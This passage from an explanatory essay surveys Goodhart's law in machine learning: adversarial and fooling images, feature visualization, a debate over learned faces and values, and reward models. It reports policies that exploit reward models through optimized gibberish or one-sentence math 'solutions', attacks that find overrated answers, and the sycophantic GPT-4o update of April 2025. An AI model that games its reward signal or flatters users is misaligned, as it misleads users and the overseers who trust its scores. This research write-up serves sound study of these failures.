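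In this framework, an ordinary adversarial example is a game with only two permitted inputs, chosen by someone who has studied the program in order to fool it. Maxwell thinks the world is rarely that perverse. He also suspects that having more options makes Goodhart's law easier to overcome, because one of them may be known to be good. That can help a cautious chooser, but it doesn't help an optimizer that always takes the highest score. In the example of the million answers, more options eventually made the result worse.

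The commenter Gurkenglas objected that Maxwell's calculation proves too much. A cat detector that mistakes close-ups of the sun for cats is less accurate than a perfect one, but those close-ups aren't adversarial examples, since they are far from any likely starting image. Maxwell replied that he was using a broader definition, which covers any input deliberately chosen to make the model err. They disagreed mainly about whether the attacker is limited to small perturbations. The broader definition also strengthens the analogy that Maxwell doubted, because a search for the most catlike picture might return a close-up of the sun that the detector scores as an excellent cat.

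Offline optimization is very close to Maxwell's game, and theorists have shown that sometimes no method can guarantee a good result, even without a deceiver. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a result about a family of convex (bowl-shaped) functions with values between 0 and 1. A program can learn these functions accurately on average from a manageable number of examples, and anyone with full access to one can easily find its lowest point. Yet no method that uses only a manageable number of random examples can guarantee getting much closer than 0.5 to the minimum value, because the location of the minimum depends on details that random examples almost never reveal.

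Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several standard search methods, it is enough for the learned function to be accurate at the points the search visits. This condition suits optimization better than requiring accuracy in a small ball around each example, because those balls include many points the optimizer will never visit and may miss the ones it does. But the points visited depend on the search method, so a guarantee for one method may not hold for a different or stronger one.

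### The contest that stopped at the warm-up

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing defences against attacks with no distance limit. The task was to tell a bird from a bicycle, which is so easy that existing models could already get perfect accuracy on an i.i.d. test set. Any failure would therefore be a failure in the worst case.

A defending model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It had to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly, but it could abstain on any other image. Attackers would get its code and parameters and could submit any picture. They would break the defence if the model confidently answered "bicycle" for a picture that all the human judges agreed was obviously a bird, or the reverse. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

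Allowing abstention makes this setup closer to a careful reward model than the usual benchmark is. A reward model could similarly give unfamiliar answers a low score, and optimization would then not favor them.

The organizers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. Two made small changes to pixels, and one shifted and rotated the picture. According to the project page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, an undefended network trained on a large image collection scored 100% on clean pictures and 92.2% on the shifted and rotated ones, but only 1.6% and 4.0% against the pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a model that scored 100% on everything. The organizers said they were checking the entry and preparing the full contest, but the page shows no later entry and no launch.

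The main question was therefore never tested. Success in the warm-up is weak evidence about the answer, since Brown and colleagues expected many entries to be tailored to the three fixed attacks and fail against others. A later competition, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), allowed large, visible changes, but its entrants competed on attacks rather than defenses.

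### Defences against unforeseen attacks

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reported that no effective defence against unrestricted adversarial examples existed outside toy settings. Most work since then has had the narrower aim of resisting kinds of change that the defenders didn't train on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) had found that the defences of the time gave little protection against such changes.

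Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) show both how large the problem is and some progress on it in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained networks on CIFAR10 against one attack, which limits the total size of the change to an image, and tested them against others. For one network, they added a training penalty that grew with the distance the attack could move the network's output scores. The penalty comes from a theorem that, roughly, the difference between a network's losses under two attacks can't be much larger than a constant times the combined distance the two attacks move its outputs.

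| Attack | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| Small total change (used in training) | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| Small change to each pixel | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| Warping | 2.1% | 48.2% |
| Recolouring | 44.9% | 65.5% |
| Whichever of the four works best on each image | 1.2% | 31.3% |

The improvement against warping is striking, given that neither network had trained on it. But when Dai and colleagues let the attacker choose among twelve kinds of change, including artificial snow and a kaleidoscope effect, no network that had trained on a single attack stayed above 9%. Defenders can add each new attack to the training, but only after somebody has described it. Wei Dai's objection applies here, because an optimizer can find changes that nobody has described.

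Some recent tests of unforeseen attacks are even narrower. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) presents a method for cleaning images before they are classified. Its "unseen threats" are small changes measured by a different norm from the one used in training. One version kept 70.2% accuracy on images of house numbers under such an attack. That is a good result, but it provides no evidence about inputs far from any photograph.

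The evidence for text is thinner. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, covers four defences, three for text classifiers and one for models that handle both images and text. Each scrambles or masks part of the input and then reconstructs it to try to remove the attacker's changes. Attackers of a similar defence for images learned to work backwards through the cleaning steps, but the survey found no comparable attack on any of these four, so their reported gains may not hold under one. This gap matters a great deal for a reward model because a policy in training adapts to the whole system that produces its reward, including any cleaning step.

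## What does a search find when it starts from nothing?

Attacks on image classifiers usually start from a photograph, so they mostly find errors near photographs. Researchers can also start from random noise and change it only to raise one of the network's outputs. They call this feature visualization and use it to find out what a network, or one part of it, responds to.

Write s(x) for the chosen output, such as a classifier's score for "starfish" on picture x. The basic method is:

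1. Fill the picture with random pixel values.
2. Calculate how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower s(x). The list of these effects is the gradient, ∇s(x).
3. Replace x with x + η·∇s(x), where η is a small step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops rising.

The choice of output matters. A classifier first calculates a raw score for each class and then turns the raw scores into probabilities:

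probability of class k = exp(sₖ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over all classes j).

Adding 5 to the raw score for "starfish" raises its probability as much as subtracting 5 from the raw score of every other class. A search for a high probability can therefore succeed by making the picture less like the other classes, without making it more like a starfish. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the journal Distill, reports that optimizing the raw score instead gives better-looking pictures, though it says the reason may be that probabilities are harder to optimize.

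### Confident answers to meaningless pictures

A search doesn't need the gradient. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures with an algorithm that kept, for each class, the picture with the highest confidence score so far. The algorithm repeatedly picked one of these pictures at random, altered it at random and ran the network on the result. The new picture replaced the saved one in any class where it scored higher.

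They built the pictures in two ways. In the first, every pixel started as noise and changed independently. In the second, a small program calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

| Network trained on | How the pictures were built | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
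| Handwritten digits | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet photographs | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet photographs | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The pictures that the digit network accepted look nothing like digits. That network misclassified only 0.94% of ordinary test digits, so its high average accuracy did not prevent it from accepting these pictures.

The ImageNet result is weaker than people often assume, because with independent pixels, evolution reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. The network was also less accurate to begin with, misclassifying 42.6% of ordinary test photographs. But random mutation is a weak search method, so the low median confidence doesn't show that high-confidence pictures are rare.

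The patterned pictures shared some features with the objects they were classified as. The one for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that evolution only had to produce the features that distinguish a class from the others, not the whole object. Many pictures repeated the same element, and when the researchers erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. A policy that makes every point twice to get a higher score from a reward model is doing something similar.

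Evolution was least successful at fooling the network on dogs and cats, of which ImageNet has many kinds. The network may have been harder to fool because it had seen so many of these animals, or a picture that looks like one breed of spaniel may also look like another, so that no single breed gets a high probability. The first explanation would suggest that more data helps, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

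Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding the meaningless pictures to the training data under a new label and retraining the network. On digits, evolutionary search still found new pictures that fooled the network, even after many rounds of retraining.

The patterned method can produce recognizable pictures. Visitors to the website PicBreeder used it to breed pictures they liked, and some of the results look like real objects. The ImageNet network's first guess often matched the name the breeder had given. So the network could recognize these objects when people selected the pictures, but selecting by the network's own score produced mostly unrecognizable ones.

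### Static, and how to get rid of it

Searches that use the gradient have a similar problem. They mostly produce high-frequency patterns, in which brightness jumps up and down from one pixel to the next. If the search runs long enough, traces of what the network detects tend to appear too, but the high-frequency patterns still dominate. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples and says that nobody fully understands them. They seem to arise partly because many networks skip or merge pixels as they process a picture, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

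*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the underlying problem as "too many solutions": a huge number of pictures produce a high score, and few of them resemble anything. The usual remedy is to maximize

a(X) − r(X),

where a(X) is the network's response to picture X, and r(X) is a penalty for looking unlike a photograph. Photographs are mostly smooth and rarely have extreme colours, so even a crude penalty helps.

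*Feature Visualization* sorts the constraints that researchers have tried into three families:

- **Penalties on fine detail.** The search pays for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the picture at every step. This removes static but also discourages real edges.
- **Random changes.** Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or resizes the picture slightly. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place stops paying off.
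- **Learned models of real pictures.** The search may use only pictures that an image generator can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it becomes hard to tell what came from the classifier and what came from the generator.

Classifiers that have been through adversarial training should need less of this help. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of pixels, and two patterns can contribute to it: a faint one spread over 10,000 pixels with a weight of 0.01 on each, and a compact shape of 100 pixels with a weight of 0.1 on each. The squared weights of each pattern add up to 1, so by that measure they are equally strong. But an attacker who can move every pixel by 0.03 can shift the faint pattern's contribution by 3 and the shape's by only 0.3. Training against such attacks pushes the network to drop the faint pattern, which leaves a gradient that looks more like a shape.

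The successful attacks on robust networks fit this account, since some made the picture look like another class instead of adding static. But adversarial training covers only small changes to the training pictures. A search that starts from noise soon leaves that range, so its result may not look like anything recognizable.

### The same model and a different search

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, produced natural-looking pictures using CLIP, without retraining it or adding an image generator. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. It turns a picture and a caption into vectors of 512 numbers each, and the score measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Like an ordinary classifier, CLIP was trained to evaluate pictures rather than generate them, but it has no fixed list of classes.

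Their main change was to have the search adjust a stack of pictures of every size from 1 × 1 up to 224 × 224, instead of adjusting 224 × 224 pixels directly. The search then enlarges them all to full size and adds them together.

The 1 × 1 picture sets a single colour for all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. That sum is very large if most of the pixels' gradients point toward more blue, but close to zero if they alternate in sign like a checkerboard. The search therefore makes broad changes quickly and fine ones slowly. In the finished pictures, the balance between coarse and fine detail is close to that of real photographs.

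When Fort and Whitaker adjusted the pixels directly, they got the usual static. Random shifts, added noise and three CLIP models at once gave the picture some structure, but it became coherent only when they also used the stack. The stack wasn't enough without the shifts and noise. The shifts and noise change what the search optimizes as well as how it proceeds, because a picture now has to score well in many slightly altered versions. One CLIP model was enough, but some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

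*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) applies much the same search to a model that takes both pictures and text. The search starts from plain grey, builds the picture from components of 8 × 8 and larger, and uses random shifts and noise. According to the paper, unconstrained searches tend to exploit quirks of one model, and the resulting pictures transfer poorly to others.

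These results are good evidence that CLIP has learned a lot about what a volcano looks like, but much weaker evidence that its score is safe to maximize. The largest picture in the stack can still produce any pattern of pixels, so the meaningless high-scoring pictures remain available. This search tends to end up elsewhere, but a stronger optimizer could find them.

The search also found an easier way to score well, which was to write the words of the caption across the picture. This works because CLIP recognizes text in images. Fort and Whitaker had to notice this before they could try to stop it. They then added a second caption, "Optical Character Recognition", and set the search to favor pictures that scored low on it.

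### Does a clear picture explain the network?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a clear picture of a volcano lets us safely conclude that the network recognizes volcanoes by the features in that picture.

Researchers took a network with one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts, and trained a small detector to tell photographs from the artificial pictures that feature visualization produces. The detector was 99.49% accurate. They then added a unit that copies the feather unit when the detector classifies the input as a photograph and the donut unit when it doesn't. Visualizing the new unit produces a donut, though the unit doesn't respond to donuts in photographs. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method and a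 different network, they made all 512 units in one layer produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

This shows only that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations misleading. To test whether networks that nobody has manipulated have the same problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared the internal activity that an ordinary classifier produces for photographs of a class and for that class's visualization. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In most layers, then, the network processes the visualization differently from photographs of the class, even though it assigns both to that class.

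Suppose a unit's output runs from 0 to 1, and someone knows exactly which picture gives 0 and which gives 1. If they guess 0.5 for every other picture, they will never be off by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extreme pictures can guarantee a smaller error. We can infer almost nothing about a function's other values from its maximum unless we already know a lot about the function.

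The theorem implies that we can't judge how well a network understands ordinary pictures by whether the picture that maximizes its output is grotesque or beautiful.

### Faces without noses

A dispute about human faces depends on this point. It began when Yudkowsky claimed that human value is fragile. If a description of what people want leaves out one part, such as boredom, the best possible future according to that description might be one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace answered that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look normal, but learned models don't leave out the nose. Almost none of the faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website of computer-generated portraits, have anything obviously wrong with them, although she once saw one made of neon green goo.

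In her view, a person trying to write human values down might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A model that learns from many examples makes smaller errors of a different kind. If AI learns her values as well as it has learned faces, she thinks it might well carry them out better than she does.

Soares was not persuaded, and asked to be woken "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that AI can learn what a face is, but expected that, of all possible images, the one the AI scores as most face-like wouldn't look much like a person.

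An online commenter thought Soares's request was confused. The portraits come from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Setting all the numbers to zero, their most likely value, gives something like the generator's most typical face. The commenter posted the result, a normal face.

A critic replied that typicality is the wrong standard, because someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most likely one. Under a language model, the most likely essay is probably one word long, or one word repeated if the model corrects for length. Finding the highest-quality essay therefore requires a reliable judge of quality.

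The portrait generator learned from such a judge, a second network called the discriminator, which is trained to tell real photographs from generated ones. Another commenter took Soares to mean the picture that this discriminator scores highest, and predicted that it would look at least as strange as early feature visualizations. That seems likely given the evidence from classifiers, but the commenter hadn't tried it. The commenter also expected the generator's faces to become strange if its training continued after the discriminator's stopped, much as a policy can learn to exploit a fixed reward model.

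### Sampling and maximizing

Grace's most persistent defender in the discussion agreed that maximizing a face score gives horrible pictures, and said this is why nobody makes faces that way. Diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, start from noise and remove it step by step until a realistic picture remains. More computing power makes their pictures more realistic, not more extreme. The defender thought future AI systems could plan the same way, by generating realistic plans and using a learned judge only to steer toward good ones.

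The difference between sampling and maximizing is partly one of degree. A steered generator produces picture x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · q(x)ʷ,

where p(x) is the generator's own probability for x, q(x) is the judge's probability that x is a face, and w sets how strongly the judge steers. With w = 0, the system ignores the judge. As w grows, it comes closer to maximizing the judge's score. (This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the logarithm of q as the score and w in place of 1/λ.)

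Suppose that the judge gives a good portrait 0.9 and a meaningless pattern 1, and that the generator is a trillion times less likely to produce the pattern than the portrait. At w = 1, steering makes the pattern only about 1.1 times likelier relative to the portrait. At w = 100, the factor is about 38,000, so the pattern is still far less likely. Above about w = 262, the pattern becomes more likely than the portrait. The defender acknowledged a similar effect in systems that plan by diffusion, where giving the judge more weight produces plans that score higher but are less and less realistic.

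The critics mainly answered that staying close to the examples also limits what a system can achieve. One argued that steering works well for faces because the generator has seen an enormous number of them, and predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces, then steered by a face classifier, would produce nightmarish faces or none. People would want a powerful AI system to find plans that nobody has thought of, and good plans like that are unusual almost by definition. Another critic added that copying a distribution doesn't take a system beyond human performance, and that the methods that do, such as reinforcement learning, show exactly the errors in dispute.

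The defender replied that a planner can learn from simulated outcomes of its own plans as well as from human plans, and people seem able to imagine strange futures without much trouble. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that sampling can only imitate. But learning this way moves the system away from the examples its judge learned from, and the defender accepted that the judge would have to improve along with it.

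The defender also thought a grotesque face was the wrong thing to fear, because its equivalent in planning is an unrealistic plan, which would fail. The real danger, in the defender's view, was that a strong generator paired with a weak judge would produce a realistic picture of a corpse when someone had asked for a happy person. This concedes a good deal, since a realistic generator removes the static but doesn't correct the judge's preferences.

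Erdil raised the related problem that a model that can learn how people act can also learn which actions would look human to the people checking it. With faces, the honest solution is easier than deception, so training does not favour the deceptive one. He thought this might no longer be true for something as complicated as human behaviour.

### Having the concept and trusting the score

The two sides were defending claims that can both be true:

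- **A model has learned a concept.** The evidence for this is good performance on ordinary inputs, or realistic samples. Grace's portraits support it, and so do the PicBreeder pictures and the volcanoes drawn with CLIP.
- **An optimizer can safely maximize the model's score for that concept.** The evidence for this would be a hard search whose winners people also judge to be good. Most of the searches that start from noise count against it.

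One commenter defended Grace by drawing nearly this distinction. The commenter argued that Grace's point, that learned models don't leave out anything important, holds even if nobody can build a classifier that survives every attack, and doubted that alignment requires such a classifier. Another commenter suggested that a picture built to excite one person's face-detecting brain cells as much as possible would probably look monstrous too. If so, Soares's test is too strict a test of understanding, since people know what faces look like.

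Some critics also thought the comparison missed the point because they had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and feared only that it wouldn't care about them. A reader replied by quoting a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky called the real problem one of communication, arguing that no set of training examples can fully define a category like "good". If examples can teach such categories much better than he expected then, Grace's evidence is relevant to his original argument, though it doesn't show that training will make the learned category a system's goal.

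How much the second claim matters depends on how developers use the model. A system that only recognizes faces, or draws typical ones, can work even if the claim is false. So could an agent of the kind Turner describes, whose values guide its decisions without giving it a score to maximize. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning select by score, but neither usually gets close to the highest-scoring answer possible. For reward models, the practical question is how far optimization can go before the score diverges from the true value.

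## What happens when learned scores are optimized?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public test of how accurate reward models are. For most of its 1,865 questions, a reward model must score one correct answer above three faulty ones, so guessing would give 25%. The best model tested averaged 84.1%.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for text that this top-ranked model scores too highly. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its only reward and no KL penalty. A fixed scrambling step turned the language model's output into unrelated fragments before scoring, which moved the search outside ordinary language. The search needed no access to the reward model beyond its scores.

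Researchers tried two kinds of scrambling on two reward models. For each of 100 prompts, they scored eight optimized texts and compared them with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Text | Top-ranked model: mean score | Texts that beat GPT-5 | Second model: mean score | Texts that beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
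| Optimized gibberish, first scrambling | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, second scrambling | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The optimized text consisted of repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. The top-ranked model scored this text 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, and none of them beat the answer to the same prompt. So the reward model was not simply giving high scores to anything unreadable, as it might have done after learning from readable answers. If it had been, a few samples of random text would have revealed the fault without a search. The model scored typical nonsense correctly, and its bad errors were limited to particular strings.

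Scrambled sentences differ from random tokens, so they need their own baseline. Zhang and colleagues also scored the scrambled text before the search began, in the set-up that later reached 43.78. It averaged −18.15, and only 9 of 800 texts beat GPT-5. The scrambling never changed, so optimization accounts for the whole rise of about 62 points. A developer who had checked the reward model on either random tokens or unoptimized scrambled text would have been reassured.

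Shorter samples would also have been reassuring. In the first set-up, the optimized texts averaged only about 7 when the reward model scored their first 1,792 tokens, but above 30 when it scored all 2,048.

This experiment shows that a fairly standard training method can find such texts when its outputs don't have to be ordinary language. It doesn't show that normal chatbot training would find them, since a chatbot's policy starts from readable answers and usually trains under a KL penalty.

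### Solutions that score well and are wrong

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to normal training. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers use these models to train language models to reason, hoping that scoring every step will give more precise guidance.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and rewarded it only with a process reward model's scores. They did this with two reward models. The one from the Skywork family estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the solution's score. The one from the Qwen family checks each step for errors, and the lowest step score is the solution's score.

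With the Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to stop after one sentence, which announced that it would solve the problem step by step but contained no mathematics and therefore no wrong steps.

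The Skywork policy wrote long solutions, so the cause of its high scores was less obvious. Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions reworded without changing the mathematics and scored them again. On new problems, training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The rest of the gain survived, but the policy got so few answers right that little of it can have come from better mathematics.

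A test on ordinary solutions would have revealed little of this sensitivity to wording. When the researchers reworded ordinary solutions, a larger Skywork model's scores fell by only 0.02 on average. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in size, but it suggests that wording can strongly affect scores on text that a policy has optimized even when it barely affects them on ordinary text.

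The results of a direct attack were also misleading. The researchers searched for short strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. Adding 100 tokens raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954 but lowered the Qwen model's from 0.658 to 0.437. The Qwen model therefore looked safer, yet training collapsed fastest on it. This is probably because the added tokens left the wrong steps in place, and the lowest step score still counted. A policy in training, by contrast, could leave out the steps altogether.

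The small policy could initially solve hardly any of these problems, so it had little chance to earn a high score by solving them correctly. On easier problems, scores and accuracy might have risen together for a while.

### Adding the failures to the training data

If a search can find answers that a reward model overrates, developers can label those answers as bad and train the reward model on them. This adversarial training raises Wei Dai's question of who supplies the labels. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. They treated large disagreement between the two models as a sign that the answer was bad.

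To check this, they asked people who weren't told which was which to compare the attacking answers with ordinary ones. An attack counted as successful if the target preferred the attacking answer and people preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, they tried replacing words with synonyms, and training a policy on the target's score for three times as long as was useful.

| Target reward model | Synonyms | Policy trained too long | Attacking policy |
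|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Each figure comes from about 50 answers. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. Few attacks on one model worked on another. These faults resemble the network-specific errors that Nakkiran found in image classifiers, but the method is biased towards finding such errors because it searches for answers on which two reward models disagree.

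Disagreement between two reward models was a good signal of low quality only when it was large. In a simulation that used a third model in place of human judgement, disagreement had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 with the quality of answers from the attacking policy. Lowering a policy's reward whenever the two reward models disagree may therefore mostly add noise on ordinary answers.

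Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional one. The best policy reached during training was only slightly better, so the main gain was that training could go on longer before it did harm. Accuracy on the first version of RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. A developer comparing the two reward models by that accuracy would have had little reason to choose the new one, which took three times as much computation to train.

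The method can't find answers that both reward models overrate, so a cue that most reward models share, such as answer length, could go uncorrected in every round. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs also made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacking answers were too similar.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models against several kinds of altered text at once. They then let an attacker edit a bad answer for up to 512 rounds and checked whether the edited answer outscored the good one.

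| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits, such as swapped letters or repeated words | 93% | 63% |
| Word swaps guided by the reward model's gradient | 95% | 65% |
| Word swaps suggested by another language model | 99% | 97% |
| Inserting an irrelevant sentence into a good answer (success is any rise in score) | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The third row shows that the protection carries over unevenly, although the attacker needed 83 rounds on average there instead of 49. Protection against edits also did little to stop inserted sentences from raising scores unless training had included such insertions.

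Tamber and colleagues then trained policies on these reward models and had a language model compare the answers. It preferred the policy from the adversarially trained reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the policy from the ordinary one in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The advantage is small but statistically significant, and the preferred policies also stayed closer to their starting points. In the strongest version of the training, the reward model had slightly higher average loss on held-out preferences than the ordinary one but still produced the better policy.

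### Does benchmark accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, so several groups have measured how well that accuracy predicts the result of optimization. They found that its predictive value depends greatly on the kind of optimization.

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers it picked. They then trained policies on 17 reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because their developers had built them from a different language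 model than the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks.

This contrast makes sense because best-of-16 only selects among ordinary answers, much like the benchmark task of picking the best of four, while reinforcement learning changes the answers themselves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during reinforcement learning a reward model scores only answers from the current policy, so its accuracy on benchmark answers, which come from other models, can be misleading.

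Other measurements for reinforcement learning are mostly low:

- Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models on each of 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks for predicting individual users' preferences. Their rankings of reward models had correlations of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 with the rankings after PPO. (These figures are multiples of 1/35, as happens when someone ranks six items, so they are probably very imprecise.) Correlations for best-of-n were low here too, at 0.09 to 0.26.
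- *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 for reward models that write out their reasons before judging.

*R-Align* also reports a more encouraging result. The correlation rose to 0.95 when a reward model got credit only if its verdict was right and its stated reasons were sound. Part of the difference may come from the narrow range of the accuracies, which all lay between 73% and 76%, because a measure that varies so little can't predict much. But reward models can evidently reach the right verdict for bad reasons, and those reasons may stop working when the answers change.

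*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and equally accurate reward models can lead to different policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more than its benchmark score. When trained against the smallest reward model, the policy raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers.

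Shang and colleagues offer an explanation for the weak link. Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but the effect of an error on training depends on the policy. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and all others are worth −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, training first pushes it toward the mediocre answer, where it can get stuck for a very long time. A less accurate reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 avoids this, so the policy reaches the best answer sooner.

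They also prove that errors on very rare answers do little harm for a limited time. Suppose the reward model is wrong only about a set of answers Z. The trained policy will stay within a distance ε of the policy that the true reward would have produced, up to training time T, if

starting probability of Z ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10·B²·T)).

Δ is the largest error, and B is a constant that depends on how the policy represents answers. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of answers.

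This helps explain why real training doesn't immediately find faults like those in the million-answer example. A policy learns from the answers it gives, so an answer it almost never gives has almost no influence. But the probability below which the guarantee applies shrinks exponentially with T, so the guarantee soon becomes useless as training continues. The proof also covers only a simplified policy that answers a single question.

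Shang and colleagues used these ideas to adjust the accuracy measure so that it ignores misranked answers that score too low for the policy to learn to produce them. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement also stayed below 0.4. They used another reward model as the true objective, so these correlations don't directly measure what people would think of the policies.

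If a reward model's errors matter only through their effect on the policy, a model that works with one policy may fail with another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found such failures in simulated control tasks. They used reward models learned alongside one policy to train new policies from random starting points, and the new policies could fail to learn the intended behaviour. Good results with the first policy showed only that the reward model was adequate for the situations that policy reached.

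### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

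OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One update added, among other changes, a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is useful on average, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

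OpenAI's standard evaluations before release also looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test results. It relied on the results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

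The trial with users was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, and so shared that signal's bias toward agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users may enjoy an agreeable answer at first even if it later leaves them worse off.

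OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the new signal's effect. Changes to the model's memory of past conversations may have contributed too. The case is good evidence that a model can pass a serious set of tests and still have an obvious fault, but it is somewhat weaker evidence about what caused the fault.

### Molecules that one predictor overrates

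When an optimized score is too high, the search may have found unusual inputs that exploit the proxy, or the proxy may have been unreliable on high-scoring inputs all along. A dispute in chemistry shows how to tell these two explanations apart.

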